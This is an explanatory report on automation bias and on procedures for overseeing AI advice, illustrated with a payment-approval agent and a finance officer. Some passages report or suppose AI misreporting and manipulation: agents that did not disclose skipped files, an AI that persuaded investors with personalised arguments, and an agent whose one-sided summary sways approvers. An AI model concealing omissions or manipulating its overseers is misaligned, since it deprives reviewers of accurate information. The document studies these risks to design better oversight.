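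Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since the faulty advice contained errors in only half of the cases, this implies a drop of about 28 points on those cases if the others were unaffected. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped, but faulty advice still lowered the scores of trained doctors.

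Expertise in the task protects people more, though again only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A payment agent could build trust in the same way by making good recommendations over a long period, and that daily experience could weaken the effect of a literacy course the officer took a year earlier.

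Reminding people to be sceptical before a task doesn't seem to help either. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked people to classify images with advice that got worse partway through, and told some of them to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice. The instruction hardly affected how people used the advice and tended to make their performance worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an account from TRR 318, the research centre where the study took place. People noticed the growing number of errors without the instruction, and their trust fell. They seem to have learned more from the AI's mistakes than from the instruction, but their trust stayed below its original level even after the advice improved.

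### Flags on particular cases and claims

A general warning that appears above all 1,000 payment requests cannot show the finance officer which ones are faulty. It can help the officer distinguish faulty requests from sound ones only by prompting a closer look. If the officer has no time for that, the warning can change only their threshold for approving requests. A flag that appears on only some requests can carry information about each one.

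Some warnings fall between the two because they describe when an AI is likely to fail. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text cautioned people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. The warning significantly reduced their reliance on wrong advice. A reader who can recognise an unfamiliar case can use such a warning much like a flag. The finance officer might use "This agent makes more mistakes with new suppliers" in the same way.

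With language models, the most common kind of flag shows the model's own uncertainty. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared one such flag with a general disclaimer. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and could change their answers. One group saw the ordinary advice, a second saw it with a disclaimer about relying on the model, a third saw it with the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw advice that implied an answer without stating it.

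The changes tended to make people rely less on both good and bad advice. Only the general disclaimer helped people rely on the right source, themselves or the model, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect of the three. Participants tended to gain more confidence after wrongly following or wrongly ignoring the advice than after choosing correctly.

This result is disappointing for flags, but it may have more to do with what the highlighting measured than with flagging itself. A model can be uncertain about which word to use without being uncertain about the facts. In a payment summary, it might give "received" and "delivered" similar probabilities, then give a wrong quantity a high probability. The officer would see a highlight on a harmless word and none on the mistake.

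*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that highlighting individual words made people agree with the AI more overall, with no sign that they got better at detecting errors. Marking the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking relations within the answer, a level between the two, led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

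Expressing uncertainty in words may work better than highlighting. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer that included an expression such as "I'm not sure, but...", though this depended on the phrasing. But if a model uses such phrases equally often with right and wrong answers, they carry no more information than a general warning.

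Sources are more useful in principle, because a reader can use one to check a claim. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that people also relied less on a wrong explanation when it contained inconsistencies.

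Citations can make doctors more likely to accept wrong advice from a language model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When doctors were wrong and the model was right, they switched 77% of the time if the advice had a supporting citation and 34% of the time if it did not. When doctors were right and the model was wrong, they resisted the advice 35% of the time with a supporting citation and 92% of the time without one.

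Part of that difference may reflect the reverse effect. The participants themselves rated whether a citation supported an answer, and a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. But the danger is easy to see in the finance officer's case. The signed delivery note does support paying the $48,000, and checking it would not reveal the warehouse manager's email.

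Flags can also make people careless about everything without a flag. Suppose that an officer who sees the agent's favourable case and no flags approves 60 of 100 faulty requests. Once the company adds a flag, the officer investigates every flagged request and catches all the faulty ones among them, but relaxes about the rest and approves 90% of the faulty requests without a flag. If the flag picks out 50 of the faulty requests, the officer approves 45 of the other 50, which is fewer than before, but if it picks out only 20, the officer approves 72 of the other 80, which is more. With these invented figures, the flag reduces the number of faulty payments approved only if it catches more than a third of the faulty requests.

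The company shouldn't rely on the agent to report its own omissions, since the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested usually didn't disclose that they had skipped files. Ordinary software could instead compare the agent's attachments with the supplier's folder and show the officer "37 documents not attached, including one email about this delivery". Unlike a general warning, this message would show the officer where to look, and it wouldn't depend on whether the agent was uncertain.

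### Awareness as a legal duty

European law nevertheless relies partly on general awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (broadly, the companies that develop them) to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

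The Act treats certain systems in education, asylum and criminal proceedings as high-risk, so a European equivalent of COMPAS could qualify, but an agent that recommends invoice payments probably would not. As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply Article 14 to most listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The original date may therefore not apply, and companies may need to check the Act's current text.

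Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act gives the duty to enable awareness of automation bias to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to choose overseers with the necessary skills, but it places the awareness duty on providers. Automation bias occurs where people use a system, and its causes include their motivation and how their organisation works as well as the system's design. A provider controls the design and can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer controls workload and incentives, so the provider cannot give an overseer with 200 cases a day more time to read them.

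They also question whether awareness is enough, and ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. The experiments support this doubt. Participants learned from the Wisconsin warnings, the lesson about ChatGPT or an instruction to be sceptical that a machine can be wrong, but this did not make them more accurate. But the Act requires more than awareness, since overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it.

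Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what the overseer would have decided without it, and many decisions have no known right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards being written to implement the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias. A provider following such a standard would find it harder to argue that a notice on the screen was sufficient, because the research gives little reason to expect the notice to work.

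## Having approvers record a judgment before they see the AI's

Approvers who are only warned about the AI's influence have to correct for it while they are already under it. In a judge-first procedure, the approver studies a request and records a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. Experiments with volunteers and radiologists suggest that this makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. An AI that gives arguments for its recommendation can still persuade many people to change the answer they recorded. The procedure also offers very little protection when the AI wrote the only summary the approver can read.

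### The five steps

For the $48,000 payment, a judge-first procedure could work like this:

1. The company gives the finance officer the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery note and access to the supplier's whole folder. The agent's summary and recommendation stay hidden, and no answer is preselected.
2. The officer decides whether to approve, rates their confidence from 0 to 100 and writes a sentence explaining why.
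3. The software locks that answer, then reveals the agent's recommendation and reasons.
4. The officer keeps the answer or changes it, and gives a reason for any change.
5. The company stores both answers, along with the times of each and a list of the documents the officer opened.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for accountants. The interface would hide the language model's panel until the accountant had recorded an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or make accountants more attached to a wrong first answer.

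Psychologists have long used the same sequence to measure the effect of advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, read an AI's prediction and explanation, then made a new prediction and rated their confidence again. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people checking an AI's answers, participants could say before seeing the AI's answer that they leaned towards answer A, answer B or neither. The finance officer should have a "not sure" option too, because an officer who has to guess may then feel obliged to defend the guess.

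### Weight of advice

With both answers on record, the company can calculate how far the agent's view moved the officer. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose the officer first puts the chance that the payment is sound at 40%. The agent puts it at 80%, and the officer then settles on 60%. The officer moved 20 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the agent, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted its figure.

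The measure is undefined when the officer's first answer equals the agent's, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, an officer who starts at 70%, sees advice of 80% and drops to 10% has a weight of −6. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, recorded weights from −6 to 5 when people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, although 86.2% fell between 0 and 1. A company that averages weights across many requests should therefore leave out requests where the officer and agent nearly agreed, or use the median.

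The same weight can also have different consequences. If the advice is 80%, an officer who moves from 40% to 60% and one who moves from 10% to 45% both have a weight of 0.5, but the first may switch from refusing to approving, while the second probably still refuses.

The weight of advice doesn't measure whether the officer was right to move toward the agent's judgment, so the company has to calculate it separately for requests where the agent turned out to be right and requests where it turned out to be wrong. An officer with a weight of 0.6 when the agent is right and 0.2 when it is wrong is telling good advice from bad, while an officer with a weight of 0.4 in both cases is discounting everything the agent recommends by the same amount.

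### Reading the material before the summary

The best recent evidence that order matters comes from a study in which Wang and colleagues asked 278 people to consider four Amazon products as purchases for a friend. Everyone rated each product after seeing its picture and description. Some participants then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, and the rest read the reviews first. Both groups rated the product again after the summary and after the reviews. The researchers had edited the summaries to be thoroughly positive or negative, so they were more one-sided than real ones.

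A summary that came before the reviews moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its direction on a five-point scale, compared with only about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, so they could still shift an opinion that the summary had formed.

Participants also ranked the sources by helpfulness. In about 28% of cases, the summary moved someone's opinion more than the reviews did, but they ranked the reviews higher. The reverse happened in only about 5% of cases. This analysis was exploratory, and a source can influence people without being helpful. Still, the finding is a reason to record officers' first answers and not just ask them afterwards whether the agent influenced them.

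Every participant recorded a rating based on a picture and a description before seeing the summary, including those who saw the summary before the reviews. That rating evidently did little to protect them. The summary lost much of its influence only once people had read the reviews behind it. For the finance officer, reading the documents may therefore matter more than filling in the form. But the experiment showed everyone four short reviews, while an officer could leave a folder of forty documents unopened.

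### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, automatic judgment. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and requiring a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this approach to AI advice. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

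| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that people followed its correct suggestions about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without it. This drop was smaller than the drop for wrong suggestions, which suggests that people got slightly better at telling the two apart. But correct suggestions were three times as common, so following fewer of them nearly cancelled out the gain from following fewer wrong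 ones.

This is only indirect evidence for judging first. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the 30-second wait may have worked just as well. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved performance on the whole task, including the choice of replacement, only for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Those people also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, so a company that picks the procedure its officers prefer may well reject the more protective one.

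In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested judging first without any other intervention. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, while the other eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The researchers separately analyzed the findings on which radiologists most often agree, because the right answers for those are the most reliable. On these findings, the radiologists who judged first were 94% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 96% for the others, and 66% accurate when it was wrong, compared with 62%.

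Judging first therefore seems to have made the radiologists rely less on the AI in general. This didn't improve their accuracy across all findings, because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. Their accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other radiologists and 94% for the AI alone. With so few radiologists, none of these differences is certain. The radiologists who judged first took no longer on average, at 189 seconds per X-ray compared with 191 for the others.

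Two more recent tests of forcing were discouraging, though neither repeated these experiments. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. Participants followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations without a warning and 53.7% when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly better than no warning. This gives no sign that the reply helped, though with about 30 people per group, it doesn't prove that the reply did harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

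In a judge-first procedure, someone who has seen the AI's advice still makes the final decision, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that this is a weakness. People are poor at telling good advice from bad, and they rely on advice too little overall. Combining separate human and AI judgments by a fixed rule gave more accurate decisions than letting people use the advice as they chose, except when the people were no better than chance. If that is right, the officer's first answer may be more valuable as independent evidence than as a defence against persuasion, which is a good reason to keep that answer even when the officer changes their mind.

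### An alert after the first reading

German breast-cancer screening offers the largest real-world example of an AI that waits for a human judgment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each could choose whether to use software with AI support. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used that software.

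The software had a "safety net" for examinations that the AI classified as highly suspicious. It gave no alert while the radiologist read the images. If the radiologist judged them unsuspicious, it then raised an alert, marked the suspicious area, and let the radiologist accept or reject the suggestion.

| Safety net in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI considered the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
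| Radiologist judged them unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Programme recalled the woman for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

The alerts seem to have been informative. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues believe the programme would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, though the second radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knew whether this had spared healthy women unnecessary tests or left more cancers undetected.

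However, the first reading was not fully independent of the AI. The software also put a "normal" tag on examinations the AI considered clearly harmless, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before opening the images. In the AI group, 59.4% of examinations had this tag. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of that difference must be because harmless images are easier to read, but Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias. Radiologists did find 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, so they did not always accept the tag. A missing tag was also a hint, since it meant the AI had not ruled out a problem.

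After statistical adjustment, the programme detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, without recalling more women. This difference can't be attributed to the delayed alert alone, because the tags may also have helped. The study was also observational, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis because some radiologists read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest. Nobody saw the alerts before reading the images, so the study can't show whether delaying them was better than displaying them immediately.

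A company could use a similar safety net for payments. The software that compares the agent's attachments with the supplier's folder would alert the officer only if they approved a payment despite a serious discrepancy, so most requests would need no second look. Like the German safety net, this alert would only push the officer toward caution, so the company would need to check that it wasn't also leading officers to refuse many sound payments.

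### When people abandon a reasoned answer

A recorded judgment seems to be much less secure against a language model that can hold a conversation than against the German software, which showed radiologists a marked area on an image. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 American investors rank three anonymised pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The investors wrote down a reason for their ranking and recorded their confidence in it, which averaged 73 out of 100. They then talked for up to ten minutes with an AI that argued for its own ranking, and 47.1% changed theirs.

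Personal details made the AI more persuasive. In half of the conversations, it connected its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, such as their job, income and household. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, even though the AI used the same evidence about the companies with both groups. Participants who heard the personalised arguments reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy or correct.

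On average, participants closed a little under half of the gap between their ranking and the AI's, comparable to a weight of advice of just under 0.5. The researchers had chosen companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order, so nobody was wrong to change their ranking. But they had also assigned the AI's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders. The ranking itself was therefore no evidence of which company was better, although some of the arguments for it may have been worth hearing.

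Participants who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards it, partly because they had the most room to move. They also rated its ranking as less correct than other participants did. So a finance officer who isn't convinced by the agent's reasons could still end up closer to its view.

Every group in the experiment recorded a first ranking, so doing this may have given some protection that the experiment could not detect. But the researchers also gave the AI each participant's first ranking and written reason. They told it to acknowledge the reason, then stress the main risk of any company that the participant had ranked too high. A company can deny its own agent this advantage by keeping the officer's first answer from it and having it write its case before the officer answers. The company could also limit the agent to one fixed statement instead of a conversation. Nobody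 has tested whether these changes would be enough, but they would take almost no money or effort.

If an agent were talking officers out of sound judgments, the company could find evidence of it in its stored answers. One sign would be payments that an officer first refused, then approved after seeing the agent's view, and that later proved faulty. Other signs would be a high weight of advice on requests where the agent was wrong, and reasons for revision that repeat the agent's wording without mentioning any document.

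### When people cling to a wrong answer

The veterinary radiologists had the opposite problem. Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers after seeing the AI's. That total overstates their stubbornness, because most of the possible findings were absent and the AI usually agreed with them. But when the AI disagreed, they still revised only about 5% of their answers, even though it was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

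The radiologists barely changed their answers, perhaps because committing to an answer made them defend it or because they didn't want to reopen a finished case. But the investors had also committed to an answer, in writing, and nearly half of them changed it. The most obvious difference is that the radiologists saw only a percentage and a flag, while the investors faced an AI that kept arguing. The radiologists were also experts at the task. Investors who described themselves as less experienced felt more influenced and tended to move further, though the difference in movement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

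Clinging to a first answer would appear in a company's records as a weight of advice near zero even on requests where the agent was right and the officer was wrong. If the agent favours payment, these would mostly be sound invoices that the officer kept refusing after the agent had pointed to a document that settled the doubt. A low weight alone doesn't show clinging, because an officer who is usually right should seldom change an answer. The company could make clinging easier to spot by asking officers for a reason when they keep an answer the agent disputes, as well as when they change one.

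### First answers that mean nothing

Officers who don't object to the procedure can also defeat it by filling in the form without first judging the request. An officer with 200 requests to clear can enter "approve, 70, looks fine" in a few seconds, reveal the agent's view and copy it. None of the experiments above measured how often this happens, and their participants had less reason to do it than someone who faces a queue of requests every day.

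Default answers on a form can hide whether someone made a judgment at all. In the radiology experiment, every answer started at 0% and "no", so a finding that a radiologist had considered and ruled out looked the same as one the radiologist had never considered. A blank form that requires an active choice would at least separate the two. Signs that an officer is filling in the form without making a judgment include answering within seconds, before opening any document, giving the same confidence and reason on request after request, and switching to the agent's answer in nearly every disagreement. A company that finds this pattern should probably require first answers on fewer requests, such as large payments and a random sample of small ones, and give officers time to do them properly.

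Even conscientious first answers can lose their independence over time. Noti and Chen had 1,096 people make predictions about 50 defendants each. Those who always saw an algorithm's prediction after making their own gradually began to imitate it. People who worked without the algorithm predicted zero risk of breaking release terms for 10.5% of defendants, and these predictions were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its predictions almost stopped predicting zero too, even in their first answers. They had learned to anticipate the algorithm's predictions, but their accuracy improved only slightly.

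If the agent were shaping officers' judgment even before they saw its recommendation, their first answers would agree with it more and more often without becoming more accurate. A company could easily mistake this for officers learning the job. To tell the difference, it would have to check whether officers' first answers had started to repeat the agent's mistakes.

Showing the advice less often may help. Noti and Chen trained a second model to decide, after each first answer, whether the algorithm's prediction was likely to improve it. People saw the prediction in only 37% of cases, and their first answers stayed more distinct from the algorithm's. Their final predictions were also more accurate, scoring 0.622 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.578 for people who always saw the advice after judging and 0.560 for people who never saw it. When advice did appear, they gave it an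 average weight of 0.81, compared with 0.32 for people who saw it every time. This was partly because they saw it when it was more useful. But people who saw advice at random intervals also gave it a weight of 0.77, so its rarity may have made them take it more seriously. An agent could exploit this extra attention, so the company should not let the agent choose when its advice appears.

### When the AI wrote the only summary

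All of this depends on the officer being able to form a view without the AI. Suppose the supplier's folder holds 600 pages in a language the officer can't read, or the officer has two minutes per request. The company hides the agent's recommendation until the officer has answered, but the officer bases that answer on the agent's four-line summary, which reads "delivery confirmed, minor discrepancies" and leaves out the warehouse manager's email. The officer records "approve, 85, delivery confirmed", then sees that the agent also recommends approval.

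The officer has followed every step except the first, but the procedure has failed. The agent's framing shaped the officer's supposedly independent answer, which the agent's recommendation then appeared to confirm. The officer may end up more confident than if they had seen the recommendation at the start, because two judgments from the same source look like independent agreement. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a summary has the most influence when it comes first, and the officer never reads the documents that could correct it.

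This failure is also the hardest to find because the records look excellent. The officers' first answers match the agent's, their confidence is high, and they rarely revise. The weight of advice is close to zero or undefined, which a manager could mistake for proof that the agent has no influence. The best clue is the list of documents the officer opened before answering. If the officer opened only the summary, the company should not count the first answer as an independent judgment. If the officer opened other documents, the company still needs to check whether the agent selected them.

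A company can check whether the agent's summary is swaying decisions by giving a sample of the same requests to officers who have the full folder and enough time to read it. If they refuse many payments that their colleagues approved from the summary, it is. Hiding the agent's view for longer, or altogether, would not solve this, because the summary already carries the agent's influence. The company has to give officers another way to learn what the documents contain or restrict what the agent may write in its summary.

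## Keeping the AI's view from approvers and second reviewers

In a judge-first procedure, the approver eventually sees the AI's view, and an AI that argues well can still talk them out of a sound answer. A company can prevent this by never showing them the AI's view. This is a form of blinding, which means withholding information that could bias a judgment and isn't needed for it. Blinding seems most useful for a second reviewer, who can then check the first approver's decision without exposure to the same influence. But a blind reviewer also misses whatever the AI got right, and will usually refuse more sound requests.

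### What a company can hide

The company could hide the agent's recommendation, its confidence or ranking, or the fact that an AI was involved at all.

Hiding the agent's recommendation keeps officers from simply agreeing with an "approve", but it also hides the agent's objections, which may be the most valuable thing it produces. Officers could still benefit from the objections if the company showed them after the officer had decided, as the German screening software did with its alerts. If the company instead showed the agent's view beforehand, but only when the agent recommended refusal, officers would soon learn that seeing nothing means "approve".

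The best evidence on rankings comes from fingerprint examiners. Police databases compare a print from a crime scene with millions of stored prints and return a list of candidates, with the most similar first. In an experiment published in 2012, researchers added 3,680 of these lists to the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied where the true match appeared. Examiners were more likely to choose a wrong print if it was at the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. The position of the true match also affected how often they missed it.

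A displayed score may have a weaker effect. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 online volunteers to compare a robber's face with three candidates that a program had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Volunteers rated the resemblance to the robber 4.21 out of 7 for the candidate with the highest score, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the 110 volunteers who identified someone as the robber chose each candidate about equally often. All three candidates were presumably innocent, so about three quarters of the volunteers made a false identification whatever the scores were.

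All three scores were high, so volunteers may have taken even 84 as a good match. In a second task, the candidates came with random personal details instead of scores, and volunteers most often picked the one who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. A company that hides the agent's confidence but tells the officer that the supplier was once caught overcharging may therefore have hidden the less influential information.

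Hiding accurate scores and rankings makes it harder for people to decide where to spend their time. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint unit that is considering removing the scores and shuffling the list, but wants more research on how this would affect examiners' results and workload. A company has an easier option, because its software can use the agent's confidence to decide which payments get a second review without showing the number to either officer.

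The case for hiding the source is weaker. Hiding it mainly protects sound AI work from prejudice, but that benefit may often be small, since the policy messages in Gallegos and colleagues' study were about as persuasive with an AI label as with a human one.

Hiding the source would also take away one of the officer's reasons to check the summary, and some idea of what to check for. A colleague who writes "delivery confirmed" has probably spoken to the warehouse, while an agent may have written it without opening half the files in the folder. An officer who thinks a colleague wrote the summary will assume that a person has already looked at the documents, when nobody has. That would make it hard to justify hiding the source from someone about to release $48,000.

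Source-blind review makes more sense as a test. The company can mix summaries by the agent with summaries by its staff, remove the names, and ask experienced officers with access to the full folders to look for omissions. This would keep the officers' opinions of AI from affecting their judgments, although the agent's writing style might reveal which summaries it wrote.

### Sequential unmasking

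Some information biases people, but they need it to do their work. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print at some point, and the finance officer has to see the invoice. Forensic scientists have developed a procedure for this, linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which examiners see information.

One case that encouraged the change was that of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official review found that circular reasoning had played a part. Examiners can start from a suspect's clear print and then "find" its features in a smudged one from the crime scene. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, describes the remedy, which works roughly like this:

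1. Someone other than the examiner removes information that the task doesn't require, such as the suspect's criminal record.
2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and documents its features.
3. The examiner sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. The examiner may then revise the original analysis only within set limits, and documents every change.

Without these limits, an examiner could rewrite the first analysis under the influence of the suspect's print. According to Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the procedure places "a balanced restriction" on changes after the examiner has seen that print.

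An expanded version covers any kind of evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, it puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a worksheet to help laboratories apply the method to real cases. Dror would have jurors listen to a recording before reading the transcript, because people tend to hear what the transcript has led them to expect. An AI summary read before the evidence could create expectations in much the same way.

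For the $48,000 payment, the officer would start with the warehouse records and write down what arrived. They would then open the purchase order and the invoice, and read the agent's summary last, if at all. An officer who begins with the invoice knows what quantity to expect and may read an ambiguous delivery note as confirming it. Unlike in the judge-first procedure, the officer first records observations ("two pallets of three received") rather than a verdict. Observations are easier to check afterwards, and the officer has less reason to defend them.

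There is good evidence that context sways experts, which is the problem this procedure addresses. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Dror reports that over 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examination mention the suspect's criminal history. These findings don't show how much accuracy a laboratory gains by controlling the order in which examiners see information.

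Somebody also has to decide what is irrelevant. If the company lets the agent do that, the agent could remove the warehouse manager's email on the grounds that the officer doesn't need it. The company should instead use a fixed rule or leave the decision to a person with no stake in the payment.

### Blinded experts

Blinding can also apply to the adviser. American courts have long worried about expert witnesses, whom each side chooses and pays. The usual remedy is disclosure. Federal rules require experts to reveal their fees, presumably so that jurors can discount their testimony. Judges can appoint neutral experts but seldom do. Robertson argued in *Blind expertise* that the present system makes experts on both sides look like hired guns and leaves jurors without a clear view of the facts.

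Robertson, a law professor, proposed that litigants use an intermediary, who picks a qualified expert and pays them to review the case without telling them which side is asking. This is an alternative to disclosure, which leaves the expert's bias in place and relies on jurors to correct for it. Most of the experiments so far suggest they would do that badly. A blinded expert doesn't know which answer would please the client, so jurors have less bias to correct for.

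In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum tested the use of blinded experts on 275 mock jurors who watched a video of a staged medical malpractice trial. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a summary for lawyers, presents the evidence as showing a large advantage for a litigant whose expert wasn't hand-picked. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* found that jurors who deliberated together also considered blinded experts more credible. In a criminal case, a blinded expert called by the defence made a not-guilty verdict more likely, but the prosecution didn't get a similar benefit from calling one.

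These experiments measured whether jurors believed blinded experts, not whether blinded experts were more often right. A litigant could also consult five blinded experts and call only the one who favored their side, so jurors would need to know how many had given an opinion.

A company can keep biasing information from an AI agent more easily than a court can keep it from a person. For example, it can give the agent the supplier's folder and ask whether the payment is sound, without mentioning that the purchasing team wants it paid by Friday. This should remove any bias from knowing what the team wants. It would not remove a tendency to approve that the agent acquired in training, because that tendency would be present in every request.

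### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the company requires two officers to approve each payment. The first has read the agent's case for approval and, as in the earlier example, approves 60 of the 100 faulty requests and refuses 18 of the 900 sound ones. The 942 requests that the first officer approves go to a second reviewer.

We can assume that a second reviewer who has not seen the agent's case performs like the unaided officer, who misses 30% of faulty requests and refuses 10% of sound ones. This reviewer would miss 18 of the 60 faulty requests that reach them and refuse about 88 of the 882 sound ones, making about 106 errors in total. A reviewer who has read the agent's case would miss 60% of the faulty requests, or 36, and refuse only 2% of the sound ones.

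| Procedure | Faulty requests approved (of 100) | Sound requests refused (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| First approver only, with the AI's case | 60 | 18 |
| Second reviewer has also read the AI's case | 36 | about 36 |
| Second reviewer is blind to the AI's case | 18 | about 106 |
| Blind reviewer only | 30 | 90 |

Blinding the second reviewer therefore halves the number of faulty payments, but it also leads to about 70 more refusals of sound requests, or roughly four delayed for each extra faulty payment stopped. The company can limit this harm by investigating disagreements between the officers instead of treating them as final refusals. The blind reviewer would object to about 130 of the requests that the first officer approved, and 42 of those would be faulty. An investigator would therefore find a problem in about a third of the disputed requests, compared with about 6% of all the requests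 the first officer approved.

These figures assume that the two officers' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. A well-forged delivery note will probably fool both of them. If *a* and *b* are the shares of faulty requests that each officer would miss, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, then

share missed by both = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

With no correlation, this is *a* times *b*, which gives the 18 and 36 in the table above. As the correlation rises, more of the requests that fool the first officer also fool the second.

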